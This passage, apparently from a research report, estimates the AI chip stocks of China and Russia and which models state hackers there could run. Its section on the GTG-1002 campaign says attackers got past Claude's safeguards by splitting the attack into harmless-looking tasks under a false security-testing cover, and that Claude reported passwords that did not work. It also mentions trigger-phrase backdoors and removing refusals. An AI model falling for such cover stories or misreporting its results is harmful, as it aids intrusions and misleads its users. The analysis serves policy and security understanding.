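This matches the earlier total, but it is weak evidence for it. The 20% is a guess, and ChinaTalk's plausible range of 10% to 30% gives a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The calculation also appears to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Training keeps an average of about 34,000 H100e busy over a year. Adding these to the 237,000 and dividing by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

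A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the speech refers to 16-bit operations, the usual basis for Chinese statistics of this kind, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is between Epoch AI's count of openly bought chips and the 2 million that includes smuggled ones.

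### How many chips smugglers brought in

Smuggled chips are the most uncertain part of the stock inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China, not counting rented chips. At the top of the range, China would have got more computing power from smugglers than from legal purchases and its own factories combined.

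A smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and resold to a buyer in China, and both steps leave traces. Epoch AI estimated the total separately from the evidence for each step, then combined the results.

To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s (H100e). Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the H100e total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100e. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported, which Epoch AI counts as about 111,000 H100e.

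Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, for example, the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers arrived. Epoch AI also raised the total because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Its central guess is that investigators and reporters find 25% of smuggled chips, so it counts each chip they find as four. At a 10% detection rate, each would count as ten. This half of the model gives 530,000 H100e.

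Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so the sellers advertise and journalists can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* nearly 100. Sales per seller are harder to estimate, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips in a normal year. It also includes an allowance for companies that import chips directly. The resale half of the estimate comes to about 700,000 H100e.

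The combined figure of 660,000 gives more weight to the diversion estimate, whose evidence includes indictments with specific quantities. Its interval is narrower than that of either estimate, which is reasonable only if their errors are independent. But several cases appear in both estimates, and the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may include some from the Supermicro case, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the interval suggests.

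ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 H100e reflects a different assumption about which chips smugglers chose. The two estimates are closer in the number of chips, at about 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. But Epoch AI assumes that roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

Newer allegations would raise the estimates. *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026) reports that American officials allege a network linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive diverted about 240,000 restricted chips. Epoch AI had counted 50,000 for Megaspeed. If each of the 240,000 chips had about the computing power of one H100, the total from known allegations would rise from 282,000 to more than 400,000 H100e, though some of the shipments may fall outside 2024 and 2025. Nobody has proved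 the allegations in court, and Faisal reports no charges against the former executive. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed that they have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

### What Huawei can make

Smuggled and imported chips depend on foreign suppliers, so China's long-term position depends on its own production. Most of that production is Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent in computing power to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6% using the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

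Huawei's Ascend chips are slow by American standards. The newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expects the best American chips to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from about five times. One reason is that export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors. SMIC also makes chips slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to finish an Ascend, while TSMC in Taiwan needs about three for similar chips.

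But memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Until recently, Chinese companies bought nearly all their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. In December 2024, the United States announced controls on these sales that took full effect at the end of the month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in the month before the deadline. China collected 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's previous chip. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

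Patel and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, are much more optimistic than most about processor production. They calculated that SMIC could make enough processors for over 5 million Ascends in 2026 if Huawei had memory for them all. But they expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends. They wrote that Huawei would not make even a million Ascends without more foreign memory.

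Huawei seems to have passed a million anyway, by using a slower kind of memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
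| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, in which the model reads the user's text. This stage takes a lot of computing but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei intends the 950DT for writing the answer, which takes relatively little computing but a lot of memory traffic. An operator with only 950PRs could still use them for both stages. Their memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, four times as fast as the ordinary server memory in the earlier example.

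The number of chips with Chinese HBM is uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. But AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* projected that Chinese factories would make enough in 2026 for about 600,000 chips, more than twice Epoch AI's figure. If Chinese factories supplied none, Huawei would make 240,000 fewer chips. At half an H100 each, that is about 120,000 H100e, or about a seventh of its output for the year.

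High prices reflect tight supply. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) by September 2026, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, because of the cost of HBM. Such prices hurt a company that needs 100,000 cards, but a hacking unit could buy eight for about $300,000, which a state can easily afford. Huawei lists two versions of the card, and eight of the smaller one, with 96 GB each, could hold GLM-5.3 at 4 bits per parameter and leave half their memory free.

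Huawei's software is also a problem, though mainly for training. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier because it takes far fewer chips and a crash loses only minutes of work.

Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia this decade. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, only about 1% of Nvidia's output. That would severely limit the training of new Chinese models. But one year of production at that rate would still increase China's existing stock of 2 million H100e by half.

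### Sales of Nvidia chips to China

Since 2022, the United States has repeatedly changed which Nvidia chips Chinese customers may buy, and Nvidia has designed new ones to comply. The first controls, in October 2022, ended sales of the A100, after China had bought roughly 198,000. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 238,000 A800s and H800s combined before a second set of controls ended those sales in October 2023. Nvidia then introduced the much slower H20.

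The October 2023 rules also require a licence for sales of advanced chips to any company whose parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is in another country. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the controls by ordering the chips through its Singapore subsidiary, though this doesn't settle whether it can rent them from another company.

In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 too. It lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and Huawei loses a sale each time they buy an Nvidia chip.

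Much the same happened with the H200, a far stronger chip. It matches the H100 in speed and has 141 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. In January 2026 the American government began to consider export applications for it case by case, and it later approved ten Chinese buyers. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July an American official told Congress exports so far had been "minimal". That month Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought it wanted to temporarily ease the shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency.

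The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States allows each company up to about 100,000, but most of them must stay outside mainland China. Nvidia has since stopped the sales without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and has no plans to ship more.

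Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by then, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to import them. If the price was about $31,000 a chip, as the Megaspeed allegations suggest, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000, so Nvidia can't have counted most of the 600,000 in that quarter's sales. The reported 600,000 may be too high. If it is right, letting the chips in could increase the computing power inside China by almost a third.

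### Who owns the chips

Most of these chips belong to companies that have nothing to do with hacking. Epoch AI gives no breakdown by company, but the approved H200 buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk's estimate of demand also consists mainly of commercial uses. It attributes 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military-related uses and industrial systems combined, about a fifth of the chips it thinks are in use running models. ChinaTalk has the least confidence in this figure because there is almost no public evidence of military use.

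A state hacking unit can still use this hardware in several ways, the simplest being through a Chinese company's AI service. China had 602 million users of generative AI by the end of 2025, counting anyone who had tried it once, and Alibaba's cloud had reported 300,000 business customers for its models in 2024. The unit's requests would be hard to pick out among those of so many users.

The provider can still read every request, but this matters much less to a Chinese operator than it would if the provider were American. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could hardly refuse the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency. The remaining risk is that a company's employees, or foreign spies inside its network, might see which targets the ministry is working on, so a cautious unit would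 keep its most sensitive work on its own machines.

Many Chinese state hackers also work for private contractors. Files leaked in 2024 from one contractor, i-Soon, showed that it sold hacking services to the police, the Ministry of State Security and the military. Such a contractor looks like any other small technology firm to a chip dealer or cloud company. It can buy a server, or rent one by the month, without a public procurement notice.

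### What military and state bodies buy

Public procurement records show that institutions close to the Chinese military can buy restricted chips. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, bought two Nvidia H200s from a local supplier, although it has been on an American export blacklist since 2001. Reuters found the sale in the records, and AsiaOne carried its report as *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). A forum post summarising the findings, *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (lasereye, 2026), gives the price as 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000.

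Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a CNN investigation that found at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying Nvidia chips in recent years. Two of them had military ties and had bought the chips within the last few months.

Two cards are far too few to train a strong model, but they suit a small team. Together they have 282 GB of memory, enough to run Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 8 bits per parameter. GLM-5.2 would need a third card, because it takes up 372 GB even at 4 bits.

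The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing power from Chinese companies, including access to H200s. The rentals may matter more than the purchase, because the owner of a chip in a commercial data centre in China can rent it to a blacklisted institution by the hour. Neither Nvidia nor the American government is likely to find out.

Among AI models, the Chinese military has shown the most interest in DeepSeek. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the defence industry around it. That October, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

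Neither finding shows that a hacking unit uses DeepSeek. Tenders describe what a buyer wants, which may differ from what it ends up using, and most public ones are for work such as planning, logistics and analysing images or documents. Hacking units have good reason to keep their purchases out of public databases, and they can download a model without a tender. The records do show that parts of the armed forces are already setting up Chinese models for their own use, so those parts have people who know how to do it.

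### What 1% of the chips could run

Suppose the state set aside 1% of the 2 million H100e in China for its hackers. That would be 20,000 H100e. If all of these were H100s, and each copy of Kimi K3 took 24 of them, the hackers could run more than 800 copies at the same time:

2,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 24 ≈ 830 copies

The real number depends on the chips' memory, which H100e does not measure. Kimi K3 needs 1,560 GB of memory, rounded up here to whole eight-card servers.

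| If the 1% were all | Number of cards | Memory per card | Cards per copy | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 8,000 | 180 GB | 16 | 500 |
| Nvidia H100 | 20,000 | 80 GB | 24 | 830 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26,000 | 128 GB | 16 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia H20 | 134,000 | 96 GB | 24 | 5,600 |

So the same 20,000 H100e could hold between 500 and 5,600 copies. Copies on H20s would process long texts more slowly, and copies on Ascends would need software that makes the model run well on Huawei's chips.

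Even the H100 figure is far more than hackers could plausibly use. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated company network. One copy of the model on 24 H100s could process that many in about 48 minutes, assuming 104 billion active parameters, chips running at 15% of their peak speed and enough work to do in parallel. The 830 copies could therefore get through about 25,000 such attempts a day. The hackers would run out of people to choose targets, check results and use the access they had gained long before they reached that number.

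Chinese hackers can run strong models despite the chip shortage. But developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai need many of the best chips to train their next models. If the shortage slows them down, the models that hackers can run will fall further behind the American ones.

### Why a Chinese state group used Claude

Chinese state hackers may use American AI services even if China has its own models and chips. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the group. It noticed the campaign in mid-September and closed the accounts over the following ten days.

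The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including scouting networks, testing flaws, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People stepped in only at four to six important decisions in each attack. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. They broke into a few of their targets. Claude sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

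Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical details that others could check, such as the addresses of the machines the attackers used. Anthropic also benefits from a story that shows its model is capable and its monitoring for misuse works well. But only Anthropic could see the conversations, and the report includes unflattering details, above all that the attackers fooled the company's safeguards with a simple cover story.

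The hackers most likely chose Claude Code over a Chinese model for its quality. AISI estimates that in the summer of 2025, the best open-weight models were six to ten months behind the closed ones at hacking. This gap matters because small errors can do serious damage to a long attack. Claude Code could also already run commands and keep track of a long job, while a group using a Chinese model would have had to build more of this itself.

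Convenience may have played a part too. An account costs little and needs no hardware, budget request or server maintenance, which would appeal especially to a contractor. The group may also have thought it unlikely that anyone would notice, or not have cared, since it could use false identities and losing an account did it little harm.

The group is much less likely to have lacked chips. A few servers would have been enough for a campaign against 30 targets, and China had hundreds of thousands of suitable cards at the time.

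The case is also weak evidence of how common such use is, because Anthropic can see only the hackers who use Claude. If other Chinese groups were running DeepSeek or Qwen on their own servers that September, no American company would have known. GTG-1002 may also have used Chinese models for other parts of its work. The report therefore shows that some Chinese hackers want Western models, but not that most of them depend on one.

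Since then, Chinese models have given hackers much less reason to prefer Claude. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network, and Opus 4.5 is newer than any model GTG-1002 could have used. A group could now repeat the campaign with a self-hosted Chinese model, which would refuse less and leave no record with Anthropic. It would still have to write the software around the model, but it could then reuse that software.

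The best American models are still months ahead, so an attacker facing a well-defended target may prefer them. In May 2026 Google was still finding China-related groups that opened accounts at American AI companies automatically. It will be hard to tell from outside whether such groups have switched models since GLM-5.2 came out the following month. If American companies report fewer Chinese hackers in 2027, the hackers may have moved to their own servers or become better at hiding.

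## Russia: GigaChat, YandexGPT and adapted Chinese models

Two Russian companies, the state-controlled bank Sberbank (Sber) and the search company Yandex, train large language models from scratch. Sber's newest model is nearly as large as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and needs almost the same hardware. A Russian operator with the hardware for one could therefore run the other, and would choose between them mainly on quality and trust.

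### GigaChat 4

Sber presented GigaChat 4 and a smaller model, GigaChat 4 37B, on 26 November 2026, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). GigaChat 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token. According to Antipov's *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026), it can take in about a million tokens at once, four times as many as its predecessor. Sber published the weights under the MIT licence, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2.

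Sber suggests two servers with eight 80 GB H100s each for the 8-bit version. The 16-bit version needs four such servers, according to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026). One server is enough for the 4-bit version.

The smaller model has 37 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token. At 8 bits it takes about 40 GB, and Sber shows it running on a single H100. A 4-bit copy should need only 18.5 GB, but Local Model Watch's *「GigaChat4-37B-A4B-GGUF」37BのMoEモデル* (2026) gives 32 GB of graphics memory as the minimum for the compressed version. A 24 GB gaming card may therefore be too small.

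Russia is short of AI chips, but an operator without a suitable card could still run the small model slowly. At 4 bits, its active parameters take up about 2 GB, so a computer whose ordinary memory delivers 100 GB a second could generate at most 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-word email would take about 13 seconds. Sber suggests using a laptop for simple experiments.

Unlike the MIT licence, the small model's licence allows only noncommercial use by individuals, so its terms exclude a state hacking unit. But the Russian state owns just over half of Sber, which could give the unit permission, and nobody can see who runs a downloaded copy.

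### How good Sber says the models are

Sber's technical report compares the large model with its predecessor and with other open-weight models.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.9% | 64.7% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on the command line) | 71.3% | 30.3% | Mistral Large 4: 77.8%; GLM-5.3: 71.7%; DeepSeek 4.1: 61.8% |
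| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 35.4% | – | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.3% |
| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 23.9% | – | DeepSeek 4.1: 43.4% |

Terminal-Bench is the closest of these benchmarks to hacking, because attackers also do much of their work by typing commands and reading the results. GigaChat 4 almost ties with GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench, but it solves less than half as many DeepSWE tasks as a DeepSeek model and also scores poorly on academic questions.

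Sber may have trained the model heavily on tasks like those in the best-known tests, which could explain this uneven profile. A model can improve quickly on short bug fixes with automatic checks and still fail at longer tasks. In its quick-answer mode, GigaChat 4 scores 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 42.6% in July, according to Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. Some of the increase may come from the software around the model, which also affects scores. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which did much worse on a private programming test than on a public one.

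ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a promotional text, says the model can work in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. In one demonstration, it adapted a Mario game to run on a Mac using the cartridge file but not the source code. Hackers need a related skill, since they often look for flaws in programs whose source code they don't have. But Sber chose the example, and one success doesn't show how often the model fails.

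The small model competes with two Qwen models from Alibaba that are almost the same size.

| Test | GigaChat 4 37B | Qwen 3.5 35B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.8% | 60.6% | 67.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 85% | 69% | 65% |
| BFCL (choosing and calling software tools) | 72% | 69% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 38.2% | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| SkillsBench (agent tasks with written instructions) | 23.8% | 25% | 35% |
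| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 70% | 85% | – |
| HLE | 9% | – | 20% |

GigaChat 4 37B is ahead at writing and repairing code, but it trails Qwen 3.6 by 10 points on command-line tasks and Qwen 3.5 by 15 points on science questions. В городе N's *Сбер выпустил самую быструю и эффективную модель линейки GigaChat* (2026), a release that Sber paid for, reports average scores over 31 tests of 62.8 for GigaChat and 59.1 for Qwen 3.6. Nearly all of that lead comes from general skills, where GigaChat scores 80.7 and Qwen 3.6 scores 62.2. Sber calls the two models about equal in programming, science and agent tasks.

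All these figures come from Sber. Faisal reports that no independent evaluator had tested the large model by 28 November, two days after its release, so nobody outside the company had tried it on the simulated networks and exploit tasks that AISI and CAISI use for Chinese models. American sanctions on Sber may discourage some testers. Local Model Watch normally measures models on its own hardware, but it left out measurements of the small model because of the model's licence.

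Any estimate of GigaChat 4's hacking ability is therefore a guess. Its coding scores suggest it could easily write phishing emails, scripts and summaries of stolen files. But its near-tie with GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench doesn't show that it can match GLM-5.3 at building exploits, because GLM-5.2 was also strong at programming and still didn't complete a single exploit in the joint British and American test.

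### Yandex's models

Yandex's best-known models were called YandexGPT until October 2025, when the company introduced the Alice AI family. Its main language model, Alice AI LLM, and a cheaper version from May 2026, Alice AI LLM Flash, are closed, and businesses use them through Yandex's cloud. A Russian intelligence service could presumably get Yandex to run them privately, but an operator elsewhere would have to send requests to Yandex.

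In September 2026 Yandex published the weights of two models it had trained from scratch. One was Alice AI Search Pretrain, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026). The other, Alice AI Foundation LLM, has 80 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them per token and has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

*Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives Yandex's scores for the second model, which got 50.5 points on a set of programming problems, compared with 50.4 for Qwen 3.5 35B and 38.1 for a much larger DeepSeek model. It did especially well on questions about Russian culture, law and history. Yandex also says that it beats the older, closed Alice AI LLM, which has three times as many parameters, in 75% of comparisons.

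These results are for a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little training in following instructions. Yandex compared it with other base models, so the figures are a poor guide to how it would compare with a finished assistant such as GigaChat 4. Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026) describes it as an experiment for a future reasoning model that will carry out tasks for users. A hacking unit could download it today and fit it on one 80 GB card at 4-bit precision, but would first have to train it to act as an assistant. Few units would do this, because GigaChat 4 37B and Qwen are ready to use.

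### Which models started from foreign weights

Russian companies have trained models from scratch, starting with random parameters, and have also adapted existing ones. Adapting a model is cheaper. A company loads another developer's finished weights and continues training on Russian text, so the model keeps most of its existing knowledge and improves in Russian.

| Model | Developer | Starting point | Weights |
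|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 4 | Sber | From scratch | Open |
| GigaChat 4 37B | Sber | From scratch | Open, restricted licence |
| Alice AI Foundation LLM | Yandex | From scratch | Open |
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Another developer's open weights | Closed |
| T-pro 1.0 | T-Bank | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Open |

Adapting an existing model can take relatively little training. T-pro's first stage of extra training used 100 billion tokens, most of them Russian, according to Hugging Face's *T-pro-it-1.0*. The target for GigaChat 4's training was 20 trillion, 200 times as many. Developers adapting a model can also change how it splits Russian words into tokens. A model built mainly for English splits them into more tokens, which makes it slower and fills its working memory sooner.

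Yandex did the same on a larger scale. It started Alice AI LLM from open weights, then trained it at length on its own data, according to *Alice AI Models by Yandex*. The model has 235 billion parameters, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, so Qwen is the most likely source, though the matching size isn't proof. Yandex has acknowledged that it started an earlier model, YandexGPT 5 Pro (February 2025), from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

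Moving to training from scratch required work on data as well as computing time. Darth Sahara reports that Yandex had to rebuild its collection of training text and double the share of factual web pages. A company that trains from scratch has to supply all of its model's general knowledge, much of which would come from Alibaba's data if it started from Qwen.

Sber has said since GigaChat 3 that it doesn't use foreign base weights, a claim it makes in *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, its page for that generation. Its models do borrow heavily from Chinese designs. GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces computation on long texts by looking back only at the most relevant parts. Like DeepSeek-V3, it has 256 experts, from which it picks eight and adds a shared one. Anyone may copy a published design, but doing so gives a developer none of what DeepSeek's model had learned.

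The claim is also easier to check than most because Sber published intermediate versions from the training run. Outsiders can follow how the model improved and compare the early versions with DeepSeek's weights. Faisal describes a model with 48 layers of one kind and 16 of another, so Sber could not simply have loaded DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers of a different kind.

Training at this scale takes serious hardware. By the same rule as before, GigaChat 4 needed about:

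6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 operations

That is about 2,100 H100s working for three months at 15% of their peak 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Sber trained the previous model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, entirely in 8-bit format, according to Hugging Face. If it used 16-bit operations for GigaChat 4, which run half as fast on an H100, it would have needed about 4,200 H100s. Yandex's 80-billion-parameter model, with 3 billion active parameters and 17.5 trillion tokens in the main training stage, needed about a sixteenth as much computing, or 135 H100s for three months at the 8-bit speed. Russia can evidently gather enough chips for one training run on the scale of GigaChat 4, but Chinese and American developers do many such runs.

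### What counts as a sovereign model

Russia's 2026 AI legislation distinguishes between "sovereign" and "national" models. Broadly, Russians must develop and train a sovereign model entirely in Russia, using Russian data. A national model may build on foreign open-source components. Critics say most Russian models would not qualify as sovereign, and the origins of the models above explain why.

T-pro and Alice AI LLM would not qualify because they were built from someone else's weights. GigaChat 4 and the newer Yandex models have a much stronger case, but a strict reading could exclude them too if it ruled out foreign training data. Antipov reports that GigaChat 4 was trained on web pages, code and documents in Russian, English, Chinese, Arabic, French, German and Japanese. Hardly any useful model could avoid foreign text, since most of the world's published code and technical writing comes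 from outside Russia.

The press uses "sovereign" more loosely. CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) calls Yandex's 80-billion-parameter model sovereign in its headline, apparently because Yandex trained it from scratch.

The category would matter to hackers only if the state required its agencies to use sovereign models. Even then, a rule for ministries and banks might not apply to an intelligence service, whose operators already use foreign software.

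### How far behind Russia is

In November 2026, Maksut Shadaev, Russia's digital minister, estimated the country's lag at six to eight months. In September, before GigaChat 4 came out, Herman Gref, the head of Sber, and Alexander Krainov, who leads AI development at Yandex, also acknowledged that Russian models were behind. Executives don't usually admit that their product is worse than a rival's, which makes the admissions credible, though both companies may also hope for more state support.

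Six to eight months is plausible as a distance from the best Chinese open-weight models. As a distance from the best American models it looks optimistic. The method that testers use for Chinese models gives these results for GigaChat 4:

| Test | GigaChat 4 | American models with similar scores | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 (65.4%) and GPT-5.3-Codex (77.3%), February 2026 | Almost 10 months |
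| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9%), November 2025 | 12 months |
| HLE | 23.9% | GPT-5 without tools (24.8%), August 2025 | Almost 16 months |

Each company tested its own model with its own software around it, so differences of a few points mean little. The order of the lags still fits the other tests, which suggest that Sber's lag is smallest in agent work, for which it trained the model most directly, and largest in knowledge. Estimates put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind the American ones. Adding Shadaev's estimate of six to eight months would put Russia 9 to 15 months behind, close to the range in the table.

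In Sber's July comparison, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 over 15 tests in its quick-answer mode, and DeepSeek V3.2, released seven months earlier, averaged 61.0. But several of the tests were in Russian, and GigaChat often matched or beat DeepSeek on those. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, GigaChat scored 13.5% and DeepSeek 29.2%, so the gap for hacking was wider than the averages suggest.

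GigaChat 4 has since narrowed that gap. Judging by active parameters and token counts, its training used more than two and a half times as much computing as its predecessor's. Another increase of that size would be harder for Sber because the supply of chips is limited. Sber can keep copying methods that Chinese developers publish, which takes few resources. If those developers became more secretive, Russia would lose a source of both ideas and models.

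### Which model a Russian operator would choose

An operator who wants the best available hacking ability would choose a Chinese model. With 4-bit weights, GLM-5.3 needs about 377 GB of memory and GigaChat 4 354 GB, so each fits on one eight-card server, and the two do almost the same amount of computing per token. Outsiders have shown that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, but no such demonstration is on record for GigaChat 4. A unit with three servers could run the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

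Russian companies are also turning to Chinese models and running them on machines in Russia, according to the business newspaper Kommersant. These companies keep their data in the country and pay nothing for the weights, so using a foreign model has few drawbacks for them.

The Russian armed forces also seem willing to use foreign models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has described Russian military systems built on Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models, Qwen and DeepSeek. Llama and Mistral's models come from countries that arm Ukraine. If the Russian military accepts models from its adversaries, hackers are unlikely to refuse Chinese ones. One Russian hacking tool has already used a hosted Chinese model to generate its commands.

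A cautious Russian intelligence service might still prefer GigaChat to an adapted Chinese model for some work. A self-hosted model sends nothing back to its developer, but the developer could have trained it to behave differently when a prompt contains a particular phrase, for instance by writing code with a hidden flaw. Such behaviour is very hard to find by inspecting the weights. The service might accept that risk when attacking foreign companies, where a bad script does limited harm, but not for programs that run on its own network.

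Sber can also offer help that Z.ai can't, because the Russian state has access to the engineers who built GigaChat 4. The state could ask them to remove refusals, train the model on material about attacks or help with the servers. A unit with few AI specialists of its own could find this more useful than a slightly higher benchmark score. There is no public evidence that Sber has done any of this.

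An operator with one graphics card could choose between GigaChat 4 37B and Qwen 3.6 35B depending on the job. By Sber's own scores, GigaChat is better at general questions and Qwen at long command-line work. GigaChat is a reasonable choice for sorting stolen documents because it can take in up to 2,500 pages at once, though a small card would run out of memory long before that. It can also work inside existing agent software such as Claude Code and Codex, so a unit wouldn't have to write its own. Both models are free to download, so an operator can keep both and switch between them.

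GigaChat 4 matters most as a fallback in case Chinese developers stop publishing their best models. Russia would still have a developer that can train a 700-billion-parameter model, and base weights for training a specialised version. Iran and North Korea could use GigaChat 4 in the same way because it has an MIT licence.

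## Russia: the chips and data centres

Russian owners have disclosed six large AI machines, with combined computing power equal to about 1,600 H100s. Sber probably needed more than that to train GigaChat 4, which suggests that Russia also has undisclosed chips. Even a generous estimate puts Russia's stock at about half a percent of China's. That makes it hard to train a leading model, but Russia has hundreds of servers and a hacking unit needs only one to three.

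### The machines on public record

| Machine | Owner | Started | Chips | Memory per chip | H100e |
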